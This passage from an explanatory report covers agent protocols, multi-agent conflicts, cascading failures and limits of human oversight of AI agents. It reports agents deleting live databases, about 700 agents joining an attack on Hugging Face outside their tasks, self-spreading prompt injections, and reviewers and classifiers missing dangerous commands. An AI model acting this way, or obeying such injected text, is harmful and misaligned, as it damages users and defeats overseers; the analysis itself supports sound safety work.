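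Huawei uses A2A between its phone assistant, Celia, and agents inside apps, and Tencent's WeChat is among the first large apps to let phone makers' assistants start messages and calls through the protocol. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built A2A into their cloud services. The foundation names these companies but does not report how many tasks their agents exchange, how many fail, or how many pass from one company to another. The Huawei and WeChat links connect firms that had already agreed to work together, so they are not evidence that agents from companies with no such agreement can safely do business.

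MCP has more measurable use. AI Central's *Protocols in Production* reports that by February 2026 MCP's developer software was being downloaded 97 million times a month, and more than 10,000 MCP servers had been published. Downloads overstate the number of users because developers' automated systems often download the same software repeatedly, but the figures still suggest that connecting agents to tools is much more common than connecting them to one another.

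### Whether agents need a new layer

The main argument for common protocols is arithmetic. If *n* companies each build their agents differently and every pair needs its own connector, then

> connectors = *n*(*n* − 1) / 2

Twenty companies would need 190 connectors to link every pair, but with a shared protocol each would need to build only one. In practice few companies deal with all the others, so the saving is smaller. Still, the Agentic AI Foundation says early users in finance and supply chains had to write new code for every pairing. A software developer at the IETF session described the same problem.

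However, ordinary web interfaces may be enough. Companies have exchanged data through application programming interfaces (APIs) for decades, and the grid company could publish one for charging offers. At the IETF session, Brian Trammell said that agents are just programs communicating with each other, though their connections change more often. Some new agent protocols also allow older methods. The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol* describes a planned standard that would let companies serve consumers' personal agents through normal web pages, an API, or their own agent for tasks that need conversation, such as a warranty claim.

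Supporters of a new layer argued that existing web protocols do not handle partial cancellations well. In their example, an agent is booking a business trip through several companies when its user says to cancel the hotel but keep the flight. The cancellation has to reach the right agents while the rest of the work continues. Mark Nottingham asked why a protocol should manage this instead of the programs at each end, and the minutes record no direct answer. His objection is stronger against Pandey's separate layer than against A2A, which is a fairly thin set of conventions on top of ordinary web connections and is optional for the charging offer.

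Competing protocols could also split agents into incompatible groups, as happened with the IoT. Besides A2A and ANP, there is LMOS, which the Eclipse Foundation developed for its own "Internet of Agents" (IBM, *什么是 AI 智能体协议？*, in Chinese). Branscombe's *The protocol proliferation problem* (2026) adds ARD to the list of protocols that confused companies have to sort through. Morabito and Tatipamula write that fragmentation of the IoT was "a business model" because it tied customers to one vendor. Makers of agents also have an incentive to lock in customers this way.

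The signs are better than they were for the IoT, though. IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August 2025, and many of the protocols do different jobs. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) reports less direct duplication between the two bodies than one might expect. But agents that share a message format can still interpret the same message differently. Two energy agents can exchange valid A2A messages while one takes "ready by seven" to mean a full battery and the other 21 kilowatt-hours. Luca Muscariello, a Cisco engineer who supports A2A, calls the protocol a "syntactic layer" and says richer shared meanings still have to be built.

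Standards that come too early can also lock in mistakes, but so far the bigger problem has been that the protocols keep changing. A2A's first stable version, in March 2026, altered the message format, so developers had to rewrite the code that reads it, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). In July, MCP dropped the sessions that linked an agent's successive requests. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* calls the new version a break with the earlier standard. Some early users of these open protocols have now built twice, even though Outshift by Cisco had presented openness as the way to avoid that ("build it open, or build it twice").

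These changes are a nuisance for a cloud service and a bigger problem for equipment that lasts 15 years. They also show that the designers can still correct mistakes. The IETF's narrow charter on discovery reduces the risk of standardising something nobody understands yet, but it leaves companies free to fill the gaps with their own directories and reputation systems. A charger's maker can avoid much of the risk from protocol changes by leaving agent protocols out of the charger. The charger then needs only a few stable commands, such as "start" and "stop", and the home agent's software, which is easier to replace, can be updated when A2A changes.

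## When many agents interact: conflict, cascades and synchronised action

An operator can test each of its agents alone, find nothing wrong, and still have trouble when they run together. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe many ways this can happen. Four of them matter most for agents that control equipment:

- Conflicting goals: agents with different goals reach an outcome that could be better for at least one of them without being worse for another.
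- Cascading errors: one agent's mistake becomes another agent's input, and the damage grows as it passes along.
- Synchronised action: many agents do the same thing at the same moment because they use similar models or react to the same signal.
- Spread of harmful instructions: a text makes one agent misbehave and also makes it send the text on to others.

Hammond and colleagues also cover collusion, such as pricing programs that keep petrol expensive, but that is mainly a problem for markets.

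### Two agents and one radio cell

Suppose a mobile operator runs two agents at night. One saves energy by switching off cells, and the other protects coverage. In an area with 250 phones, their decisions about cell B come down to two rules:

> Energy agent: if B's load is below 20%, switch it off.
>
> Coverage agent: if more than 5% of the phones have a weak signal, switch B on.

Each agent checks every five minutes, and they take turns to act.

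| Time | Cell B | B's load | Phones with a weak signal | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | On | 15% | 5 (2%) | Energy agent switches B off |
| 0:05 | Off | None | 30 (12%) | Coverage agent switches B on |
| 0:10 | On | 15% | 5 (2%) | Energy agent switches B off |

Neither position of the switch satisfies both rules, so by six o'clock the agents have switched the cell 72 times. If B serves 30 phones, they are forced to move between cells about 2,160 times in total, and some calls will drop. Each agent would pass if tested alone, because B would stay off or stay on. An LLM agent might notice the pattern in its log, which a fixed program would not. But it might also conclude that a fault keeps undoing its work and look for a way to prevent that.

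The simplest remedy is to set a priority. If coverage always comes first, B stays on and the switching stops, but the operator saves no energy. At 500 watts, B uses 3 kilowatt-hours over the six hours.

A lock prevents anyone from changing a cell for a set time after its last change. With a one-hour lock, the agents switch B six times a night instead of 72, but 25 extra phones then have a weak signal for an hour at a time, even if someone needs to make an emergency call. A design in *Towards Energy- and QoS-aware Load Balancing for 5G Advanced* (2025) has a similar effect. Only one program may switch cells on or off, about once every 535 seconds, while a faster program just moves phones as instructed. This reduces switching, but the network may take nearly nine minutes to wake a cell when a crowd arrives.

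A coordinating agent could look for a compromise that neither agent would find alone. Suppose B can run at a lower power that uses 250 watts and leaves 10 phones (4%) with a weak signal. This uses as much energy as having B on half the time, and it keeps coverage within the limit all night. To choose it, the coordinator needs data from both agents, and somebody has to decide how many kilowatt-hours it is worth using to avoid a weak signal. The coordinator also takes time to decide, and if it fails or an attacker takes it over, both agents go wrong at once.

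Operators can mix control programs from many suppliers (*Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, 2025), so a supplier may never have tested its program alongside the others. *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) simulated four such programs, including one that switches off underused cells, and counted about 118 conflicts per run with nine radio units and 100 users. Its method resolves a conflict only when the expected benefit clearly outweighs the downsides of intervening, and otherwise waits or ignores it. The method intervened in about a fifth of cases.

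Wadud and colleagues emphasise that each of these interventions was worth 3.9 times as much as under a policy of always intervening. But their own figures show that the total benefit was lower:

| Policy | Interventions per run | Benefit per intervention | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always intervene | 118 | 0.034 | 4.0 |
| Their method | 23 | 0.132 | 3.1 |
| Intervene whenever the expected benefit exceeds the cost | 53 | 0.103 | 5.5 |

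Being very selective therefore meant missing useful interventions. The benefit is also measured with the researchers' own formula, which they do not claim predicts real losses.

*Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026), a later paper by the same group, simulates conflicting requests to change a cell's power. If the coverage program requests 1 decibel more and the energy program requests 1 decibel less in the same half-second, the requests cancel out. Whether this matters depends on how strong the signal already is. The method lets both requests through when the signal is safely above the operator's minimum, blocks the cut when it is clearly below, and waits when the forecast is too uncertain to tell. It made 30% fewer unnecessary interventions, but it saved no more energy than a fixed priority. A fixed priority may be good enough where unnecessary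 interventions do little harm.

### A million homes and one cheap hour

If a million home agents each move a 2-kilowatt load, such as a water heater, into the same cheap hour, they add 2 gigawatts of demand:

> 1,000,000 × 2 kW = 2,000,000 kW = 2 GW

For comparison, a 2017 EU regulation requires operators of the continental European grid to prepare for a sudden imbalance of 3 gigawatts, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. A jump in demand strains the grid much as the loss of a power station does. One million homes alone would therefore stay within that margin, but 1.5 million would use all of it, as would one million if a 1-gigawatt power station failed at the same moment.

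The comparison somewhat overstates the danger from the homes, because grid operators can learn that demand jumps at two every morning and schedule power stations to meet it, whereas they can't know when a reactor will fail. The greater danger is a jump that nobody forecast, for instance on the first night of a new tariff or after a software update. Far fewer homes can also cause problems locally. If 100 homes on one street each start a 7-kilowatt car charger at the same time, they draw 700 kilowatts, which may be more than the local transformer can carry.

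A shared price signal can synchronise homes' electricity use without any AI, because a million ordinary timers set to the same cheap hour would all switch on together. Shared models can synchronise homes even when their tariffs differ. Hammond and colleagues warn that a vast number of agents that look different to their users may run on only a handful of models. If a storm is forecast, agents using the same model might all decide to charge the car immediately. They could also react alike to a false announcement of free electricity. Hammond and colleagues cite research from 2019 in which coordinated misinformation about energy use could destabilise a grid and even cause blackouts.

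Agents that respond to prices also change them. Suppose every agent picks the hour that was cheapest last night. They all choose two o'clock, their demand raises the price, and the next night they all choose three o'clock. The peak in demand moves but doesn't shrink. In faster markets, such feedback can do damage before people have time to react. In May 2010, US shares lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes. Later studies found that automated trading programs contributed to the fall but did not start it, and that a temporary halt in trading gave the market time to recover.

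Random delays help more when they spread the load over a longer period. If each water heater runs for an hour and starts at a random time within the cheap hour, demand rises by about 33 megawatts a minute instead of all at once, but it still reaches 2 gigawatts, and half of the electricity is used after the cheap hour ends. If the starting times are spread over five hours, only about 200,000 heaters run at once and the peak falls to 400 megawatts, but most households miss the discount.

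Giving homes different tariffs avoids this cost. If the power company divides the homes into five equal groups, each with its own cheap hour, demand again stays near 400 megawatts and every household gets the full discount. The groups stay equal only if households can't freely switch between them. Hammond and colleagues expect AI assistants to make it much easier to compare and switch services, so a million agents might all pick the group with the most convenient hour.

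An agent told to keep the bill low also has a reason to skip a voluntary delay, because its household gains while everyone shares the strain on the grid. In GovSim, a 2024 benchmark that Hammond and colleagues describe, groups of LLM agents shared a lake for fishing, a pasture, or an environment that their factories polluted. Each agent gained by taking more, but the resource collapsed if they all did. The best of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.

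In another experiment, groups of agents played a game over several generations, and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Groups of Claude agents cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time. GPT-4 groups started at about 70% and declined, and Gemini groups were often below 60%. These models are now old, and newer ones may cooperate more. But the differences suggest that a grid company shouldn't rely on its customers' agents to cooperate. A delay built into the charger or water heater would work with any model.

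### How an error becomes an outage

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies use the term "structural risks" for failures that come from the connections between agents. In their hypothetical scenario, one agent plans the work, another retrieves information and others carry out tasks. A small flaw in the software that coordinates them makes the agents keep replanning and handing one another vague subtasks. If each vague task becomes three new ones, a single task becomes 243 after five rounds.

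The extra messages and tool calls strain the system until parts of it stop responding. Some agents then invent the missing results, and others accept them as true. Amid these errors, one agent picks a malicious or badly configured tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system. The instructions take over another agent that other agents trust, allowing the attacker to insert false information and extract private data. Many things must go wrong for this scenario to happen, and the agencies do not estimate how likely it is.

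An outage at Amazon's AWS in October 2025 went through a similar sequence without any AI agents. (The disruption that reportedly involved Kiro came two months later.) According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, it began in the software that keeps the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service, up to date. A planner regularly writes a new list of addresses. Three copies of a program called an enactor, in separate locations, put the lists into use. AWS runs three so that the work continues if one fails. Late on 19 October, two of them interfered with each other:

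1. One enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in use. It then ran into unusual delays while putting the list into use.
2. Meanwhile, the planner wrote many newer lists, and a faster enactor put one of them into use.
3. The slow enactor, whose check was now out of date, replaced the new list with its old one.
4. The fast enactor deleted lists that were far out of date, including the one now in use.

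This left DynamoDB's main address in the region with no entries, so nothing could use that address to make new connections to DynamoDB. The automation couldn't repair the fault, so engineers had to restore the entries by hand. They finished in under three hours, but the whole disruption lasted more than 14.

Recovering other systems that had depended on the database took most of the remaining time. The software that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its registrations for many of them and tried to renew them all. It had so many to process that renewals expired before it could finish them, and it put them back in the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this. They limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines.

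New servers later came into service before their network settings arrived, so automatic health checks alternately failed and passed them. Other software kept removing working equipment and putting it back, much as the two agents did with cell B. Engineers restored the lost capacity by turning off part of the automation.

### What agents add to an old problem

Cascades and the main defences against them are much older than AI agents. AWS said it would limit how much capacity its software can remove at once and would slow down incoming work when queues get long. A company could apply both limits to agents without knowing why they misbehave.

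Agents make some parts of the problem harder. AWS's engineers could trace the fault to one outdated check, but a failure among LLM agents may come from an unlucky combination of messages that is hard to reproduce. An agent may also improvise when something blocks it, as the one at PocketOS did, whereas the slow enactor could only keep retrying its update.

Errors in ordinary language are also harder for software to catch. A program can reject an empty address list, but a sentence such as "the warehouse confirmed delivery" looks the same whether it is true or false. In *Security of Internet of Agents*, a survey of security threats, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025) call the spread of invented statements between agents a "hallucination cascade".

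Hammond and colleagues tested how quickly facts disappear in a chain of models. They had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each of 100 news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with humour, and answered the questions from each new version. The share it answered correctly fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly 6% of the remaining facts per rewrite. A humorous rewrite may drop details on purpose, and GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so the rate is weak evidence of how accurately current agents would pass on an invoice. Still, the experiment shows that a loss that looks acceptable in one step can become serious after eight.

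Agents may also stop some cascades. The enactor's clean-up process considered only the address list's age, whereas an agent asked to delete the list might have noticed that it was in use and that nothing would replace it. It is unclear whether an agent would notice this reliably, and calling a language model for each of hundreds of thousands of address records would be slow.

### Instructions that spread

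A prompt injection can spread from agent to agent if its text includes an instruction to pass it on. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which a single manipulated image could compromise a network of up to a million agents through their routine exchanges. The number of rounds of exchanges needed grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of compromised agents doubles each round, for example, 20 rounds are enough to reach a million. Another 2024 study spread an attack through plain text instructions, which each compromised agent automatically forwarded.

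These attacks need a channel that can carry instructions, such as long messages in ordinary language. The pumping station described earlier accepts only a pressure value from its agent, and a household's agent could similarly send the grid company meter readings in a fixed format. Fixed formats limit what agents can do for one another, so they suit routine exchanges better than negotiations.

Agents can also draw one another into harmful work without an outside attacker. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents took part despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

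### Can agents catch one another's errors?

Several agents can also be safer than one, because a second agent may notice what the first one missed. Suppose three agents each judge whether a payment is legitimate, each is wrong 10% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when two or all three of them are:

> 3 × 0.1<sup>2</sup> × 0.9 + 0.1<sup>3</sup> = 2.8%

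Now suppose that half of each agent's errors come from a weakness they all share, such as believing a well-written merger announcement. All three are then wrong together in 5% of cases, and the majority's error rate is about 5.8%. This is still better than one agent, but the company gets much less protection than it expected from paying for three.

Agents are likely to share weaknesses if they run on the same model, and may share them even if they do not. Hammond and colleagues note that few companies can afford to build the most advanced models and that the training data of different models overlaps heavily. They recommend using a variety of models and introducing updates gradually, so that a new fault does not appear everywhere at once. Using different sources of information can matter as much as using different models, as with the independent meter readings in Xia's simulations.

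Differences between agents can also cause problems when they have to act together. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American custom of moving right for an emergency vehicle and another on the Indian custom of moving left. Both models were meant to let the vehicle through, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Two copies without the special training failed in two. The researchers chose customs that clash, so the failure rate does not show how often agents from different makers would get in each other's way. Agents that could agree on a side beforehand would probably do much better, but drivers often have no time to discuss it.

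Extra agents can also create new faults. AWS ran three enactors so that one failure would not stop the work, but two of them working at once caused the outage. Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who registers thousands of fake agents to outvote the real ones. This would have been easy on Moltbook. Agents can also follow other agents instead of correcting them, as many did in the attack on Hugging Face.

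A company can get some of the benefits of variety while limiting these drawbacks by separating checking from acting. For example, one agent proposes a payment, and a second agent, with a different model and its own access to the delivery records, looks for reasons to refuse it. The checker can block the payment but cannot make one, so the two agents can't undo each other's work as the radio agents did. The rewriting experiment had no such checker, so it does not show how many of the lost facts a different model would have caught. A company could test its own checker by planting known errors in its records and counting how many the checker misses.

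## Human oversight of agents that act faster than people

A company can also have a person check its agents. How much protection this adds depends on whether that person can do four things:

- understand what the agent is doing and what could go wrong
- approve or refuse an action beforehand
- interrupt a task that is under way
- reverse an action afterwards

An overseer may have some of these abilities without the others. For example, a clerk may approve payments without understanding them, which adds little except delay, and an engineer may understand that a change is harmful but have no way to stop it. Some systems also let an overseer edit an action instead of only approving or rejecting it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a setting in Amazon's Bedrock Agents service that lets a person change the details of an action before it runs.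 A clerk could use it to remove the disputed $150 delivery charge from the chair invoice and pay the rest.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, cites interviews that identified four forms of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it in real time, and reviewing its work later. Only monitoring requires a person to keep pace with the agent, so the other three suit fast agents better.

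### In, on and out of the loop

A human in the loop approves each action before it happens. A human on the loop watches and can intervene, and a human out of the loop finds out afterwards what happened, if at all.

| | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocking a door for a courier | The resident approves by phone while the courier waits | The resident gets 30 seconds' notice and can cancel | The resident reads about it in the evening |
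| Paying a supplier | A clerk approves the payment | The payment waits four hours, and a clerk can cancel it | An auditor finds any mistake next month |
| Changing when phones leave a radio cell | An engineer approves the new threshold | An engineer watches the results and can restore the old threshold | Staff see a monthly summary |

Being on the loop helps only if the person is fast enough:

> time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is done

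The door lock often fails this test, because 30 seconds is too short if the resident's phone is in another room, and locking the door again doesn't remove someone who is already inside. The payment passes as long as a clerk is on duty during those four hours. The engineer may have several minutes to correct a switching threshold, but no person can supervise the base station's scheduling decisions, which take milliseconds. At PocketOS, the deletion took nine seconds, so a developer watching the screen would probably have been too late to stop it.

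### How many approvals one person can give

Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day, and a person needs three minutes to review one properly.

| Share sent for approval | Requests a day | Review time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,000 | 100 hours |
| 5% | 100 | 5 hours |
| 1% | 20 | 1 hour |

Reviewing everything would take 13 people working eight-hour shifts. If only 5% is reviewed, one person can do the work, provided the requests arrive during office hours. If the agent runs day and night and its requests can't wait, covering all 168 hours of the week takes at least four or five employees. Requests can also arrive together, and if a storm produces 40 within a few minutes, the last one waits nearly two hours.

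Having people review 1% of an agent's actions instead of 5% saves four hours a day but lets more harmful actions through. Suppose 20 of the agent's 2,000 daily actions would do harm. If software picks actions for review at random, a 5% share contains one harmful action a day on average, and a 1% share contains one every five days. Software that ranks actions by risk would catch more. For example, it might place 16 of the harmful actions among the 100 riskiest and 8 among the 20 riskiest, so reviewing the smaller share would miss eight more each day. Reviewers who see only the riskiest actions also learn little about the agent's ordinary work. Adding ten random actions a day would take half an hour and could reveal mistakes that the ranking misses.

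Sending more requests can also make the reviewer less careful. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 agent actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and then became steadily less reliable. When the reviewer received every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it received only 64% of all actions. This result follows from the assumed fatigue, so it doesn't show what share of actions is best to send to real people.

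### Which actions a person should see

In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend classifying actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. They say designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The time available also matters, because approval can come too late to be useful.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Whom can it affect? | How long can it wait? | Suitable oversight |
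|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim a hall lamp | Yes | The household | It hardly matters | A log |
| Pay a known supplier $300 | Usually | Two companies | Days | A delay and spot checks |
| Pay $4,000 into a new account | Rarely | Two companies | Days | Approval |
| Change one cell's switching threshold | The setting, but not dropped calls | Hundreds of phone users | Minutes | Fixed limits and automatic rollback, with an engineer watching |
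| Delete a live database | Only with a separate backup | Every customer | Usually hours | Approval, then a delay before permanent deletion |

A person may be able to review all of an agent's irreversible actions. In a study by Anthropic, 0.8% of agents' tool calls appeared irreversible, according to the newsletter Latent Space. At that rate, an agent that takes 2,000 actions a day would take 16 irreversible ones, which a person could review in 48 minutes at three minutes each. But nearly half of the tool calls in the study came from software development, where programmers can undo many changes. The share would probably be higher for an agent that sends letters or pays invoices.

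Sorting actions one by one can also miss harm that builds up. Each time the two radio agents switched cell B on or off, the change was reversible, but 72 switches in a night still disrupted calls. A limit on repetitions would catch this without taking the reviewer's time.

### How readily people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The company also hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

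Anthropic had an interest in these results, which it published to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers also had none of their own data at risk. The check did somewhat worse on real cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check missed 17% of 52 actions that went beyond what the company's employees had authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says the check is not "a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

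The testers' refusal rates change the staffing calculation considerably. At a 17% refusal rate, a reviewer who sees 20 requests a day, 8 of them harmful, would stop about 1.4 harmful actions. A reviewer who sees 100 requests a day, 16 of them harmful, would stop about 1.8 if the rate fell to 5% after the first 50. Four more hours of work would therefore prevent one extra harmful action every two or three days. An accountant checking her own company's payments would probably do much better than the testers, but she could still get tired.

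People review some requests more carefully than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, according to Anthropic, though some may just prefer a different approach. Reviewing one plan also takes less time than reviewing 50 commands, but the agent may depart from the plan after the user approves it.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing the code can miss harmful actions, since a command can delete data without leaving any sign in the finished code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than others, so awareness alone may not help. The survey relies on self-reports and does not represent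 all developers.

A person who checks an agent's work closely can still miss a fault. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily noticed faults that made a test fail. When the code was wrong but passed the available tests, they often missed the fault and remained highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others misread the evidence of a fault. Similarly, an approver who sees that an invoice adds up may overlook that the bank account is new.

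As users gain experience, they move from approving actions to watching for problems. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic data from early 2026 in which new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose from about 5% to 9% of work steps. Watching for problems may be a sensible use of limited attention, but the figures don't show whether users interrupted in time. Users often stepped in to add missing information or because the agent was slow, rather than to prevent damage.

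### Automation bias and lost skills

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI and were less likely to correct its errors when doing so took extra effort. A payment screen that requires one click to approve but a written reason to refuse would discourage correction in the same way.

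Automation bias is stronger in some settings than in others. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field. Many of the others paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. This is a reason to expect less bias from clerks and engineers doing their own jobs than from hired testers, though the survey did not cover agents that send hundreds of requests a day.

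Long use of automation can also weaken the skills that oversight needs. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made this argument about industrial plants and aircraft:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, including emergencies.
2. An operator who seldom controls the process by hand loses the skill to do it well.
3. Emergencies are harder to handle than normal operation, so they demand more skill than usual.
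4. Automation therefore makes the operator less able to do the part of the job that remains.

Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they mean. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the staff, the staff cannot easily tell when one of those decisions is wrong.

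The last point is weaker for LLM agents, because companies often use them to save time on work that staff can judge themselves. A clerk can recognise a wrong bank account even if an agent processes invoices faster. The loss of skill seems more likely to carry over. One of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said that generating everything with AI had made their coding skills rusty. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue from a wider review of research that overseeing agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires. Their position paper does not measure how fast this happens to people who supervise agents in a control room or an accounts department.

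They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, preserving their skills, and adding deliberate pauses at important decisions. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift. An accounts department could similarly have each clerk process ten invoices a week without the agent. This costs money, and Bainbridge notes that the most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice.

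### When a service depends on the agent

An off-switch stops an agent from taking further actions, but the systems it controls stay as the agent left them. If an energy-saving agent has switched off 40 radio cells, stopping it at six in the morning leaves those cells off as people wake up and use their phones. If a payment agent stops after sending a transfer but before recording it, whoever takes over may pay the supplier twice.

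The operator therefore has to define a safe state in advance. For the radio network, it might be the last settings that worked, with every cell switched on. A heating system can return to an ordinary thermostat set to 18 degrees. A front door might stay locked from the outside but always open from the inside, so that nobody is trapped in a fire. A payment agent may be safe to stop, as long as staff know which transfers are incomplete.

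Bainbridge recommends automatic shut-down where stopping a process is simple and cheap, but some processes cannot be stopped both quickly and safely. An aircraft in flight, for example, has to be stabilised instead. If a failure develops within seconds, people are too slow, so the response has to be automatic. If no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says nobody should build the process. In the water example, the independent pressure switch provides a reliable automatic response.

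When a failure is slow enough to hand control to a person, that person needs to know what is happening. Bainbridge writes that operators who ran processes by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for the current state. An engineer who gets an alarm at three in the morning has no such preparation. A short handover note could list the agent's recent changes, its unfinished tasks and the readings it flagged as unreliable. The engineer should check the note against independent measurements, since the agent may have stopped because its assessment of the situation was wrong.

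A manual fallback also needs enough people. Suppose an agent that handles 400 invoices a day is shut off, and the company has kept three clerks who can each process four an hour. They can handle 96 in an eight-hour day, so the backlog grows by 304 a day and reaches 1,520 after a five-day week. If the company has also kept an old script that can pay 80% of the invoices, only 80 a day are left for the clerks, which they can handle.

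Drills can show whether such arrangements work. On a quiet day, the company stops the agent without warning the staff and measures how long they take to regain control and how large the backlog becomes. Drills cannot reproduce faults nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies rather than responses to specific failures.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend "graceful degradation", in which an agent keeps some functions when others fail. Bainbridge warns that this can hide a failure and says automatic systems should "fail obviously". For example, an agent might keep raising a pump's speed to compensate for a leak, so the pressure looks normal until the pump reaches its maximum. An alarm that sounds whenever the pump runs unusually fast for the pressure it produces could reveal the problem while the water keeps running.

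### The dispute over critical services

The agencies behind the May 2026 guidance belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Their case for caution has roughly these steps:

1. Agents may behave unexpectedly, and greater autonomy increases the effect of design flaws and configuration errors.
2. Current tests and standards cannot reliably show how an agent will behave in use.
3. Agents can act faster than people can monitor them.
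4. Until tests and standards improve, organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and put resilience, reversibility and containment before efficiency.

Many telecommunications operators are nevertheless pursuing high autonomy in networks that emergency services depend on. Their programmes suggest a different argument:

1. A large network produces more alarms and possible adjustments than its staff can handle.
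2. Customers suffer while a fault waits for an engineer.
3. Software can test many changes beforehand and reverse them if they fail.
4. Operators should therefore let software handle routine faults, and keep people for exceptions.

The first three steps of the agencies' case are well supported. Agents deleted live data at Replit and PocketOS, and the best agent in CTBench fully solved less than half of the fault tasks. But the agencies don't specify what counts as low risk. They also recommend human approval before an agent resets a system or deletes critical records, so they seem to expect some agents to do riskier work. If risk depends on the action, a small, reversible change to one radio cell could be acceptable even in a critical network.

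The operators' first two premises are also plausible, but they support automation in general, not necessarily LLM agents. A fixed program can restart a failed component in seconds, and a small prediction model can save energy. The agencies' guidance is mainly about LLM agents, so it doesn't apply to much of the automation operators already use. The third premise holds for settings but not for dropped calls, and a digital twin can be wrong, as in the stadium example.

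Whether it is worth waiting for a person depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's action is harmful, *H* the harm it would do, *c* the share of harmful actions the person catches, and *D* the harm caused by waiting. Approval is then worthwhile if

> *c* × *p* × *H* > *D*

Suppose 600 phones have poor service and waiting for approval delays the remedy by 19 minutes, which adds 11,400 phone-minutes of poor service. If 2% of the agent's remedies are harmful and a harmful one disrupts 20,000 phones for half an hour, then *H* is 600,000 phone-minutes. An engineer who catches every harmful action prevents 12,000 phone-minutes of disruption on average, so waiting is barely worthwhile. An engineer who catches only half prevents 6,000, which is less than the delay adds. If fixed limits confine any mistake to 2,000 phones, even catching every harmful action prevents only 1,200.

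The argument that slow human decisions also cause harm is therefore strong when delay does a lot of harm and limits keep mistakes small, but weak for payments and for changes that can wait until morning. The calculation also gives a failed emergency call the same weight as a slow video, which no operator should accept. Operators rarely publish the information needed to estimate *p*, so outsiders can't check whether their agents would pass.

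In a July statement, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) called agentic AI a potential "force multiplier" for people who defend computer systems. It advised organisations to start with lower-risk uses and allow more autonomy only as their confidence and safeguards mature. An agent that disconnects one infected laptop at night can stop an attack from spreading before staff can respond, and they can reconnect the laptop later if the agent was wrong. Wrongly disconnecting a hospital's main server would be more serious, because it could disrupt patient care before staff reconnected it.

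### Extending autonomy in stages

The agencies recommend increasing an agent's access and independence gradually, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand them or cut them back. They leave the evidence required to each organisation. For an agent that adjusts switching thresholds, an operator might use these stages:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to move on | Reasons to step back |
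|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Propose changes that nobody carries out | 300 varied proposals with no harmful ones, as judged by engineers | None |
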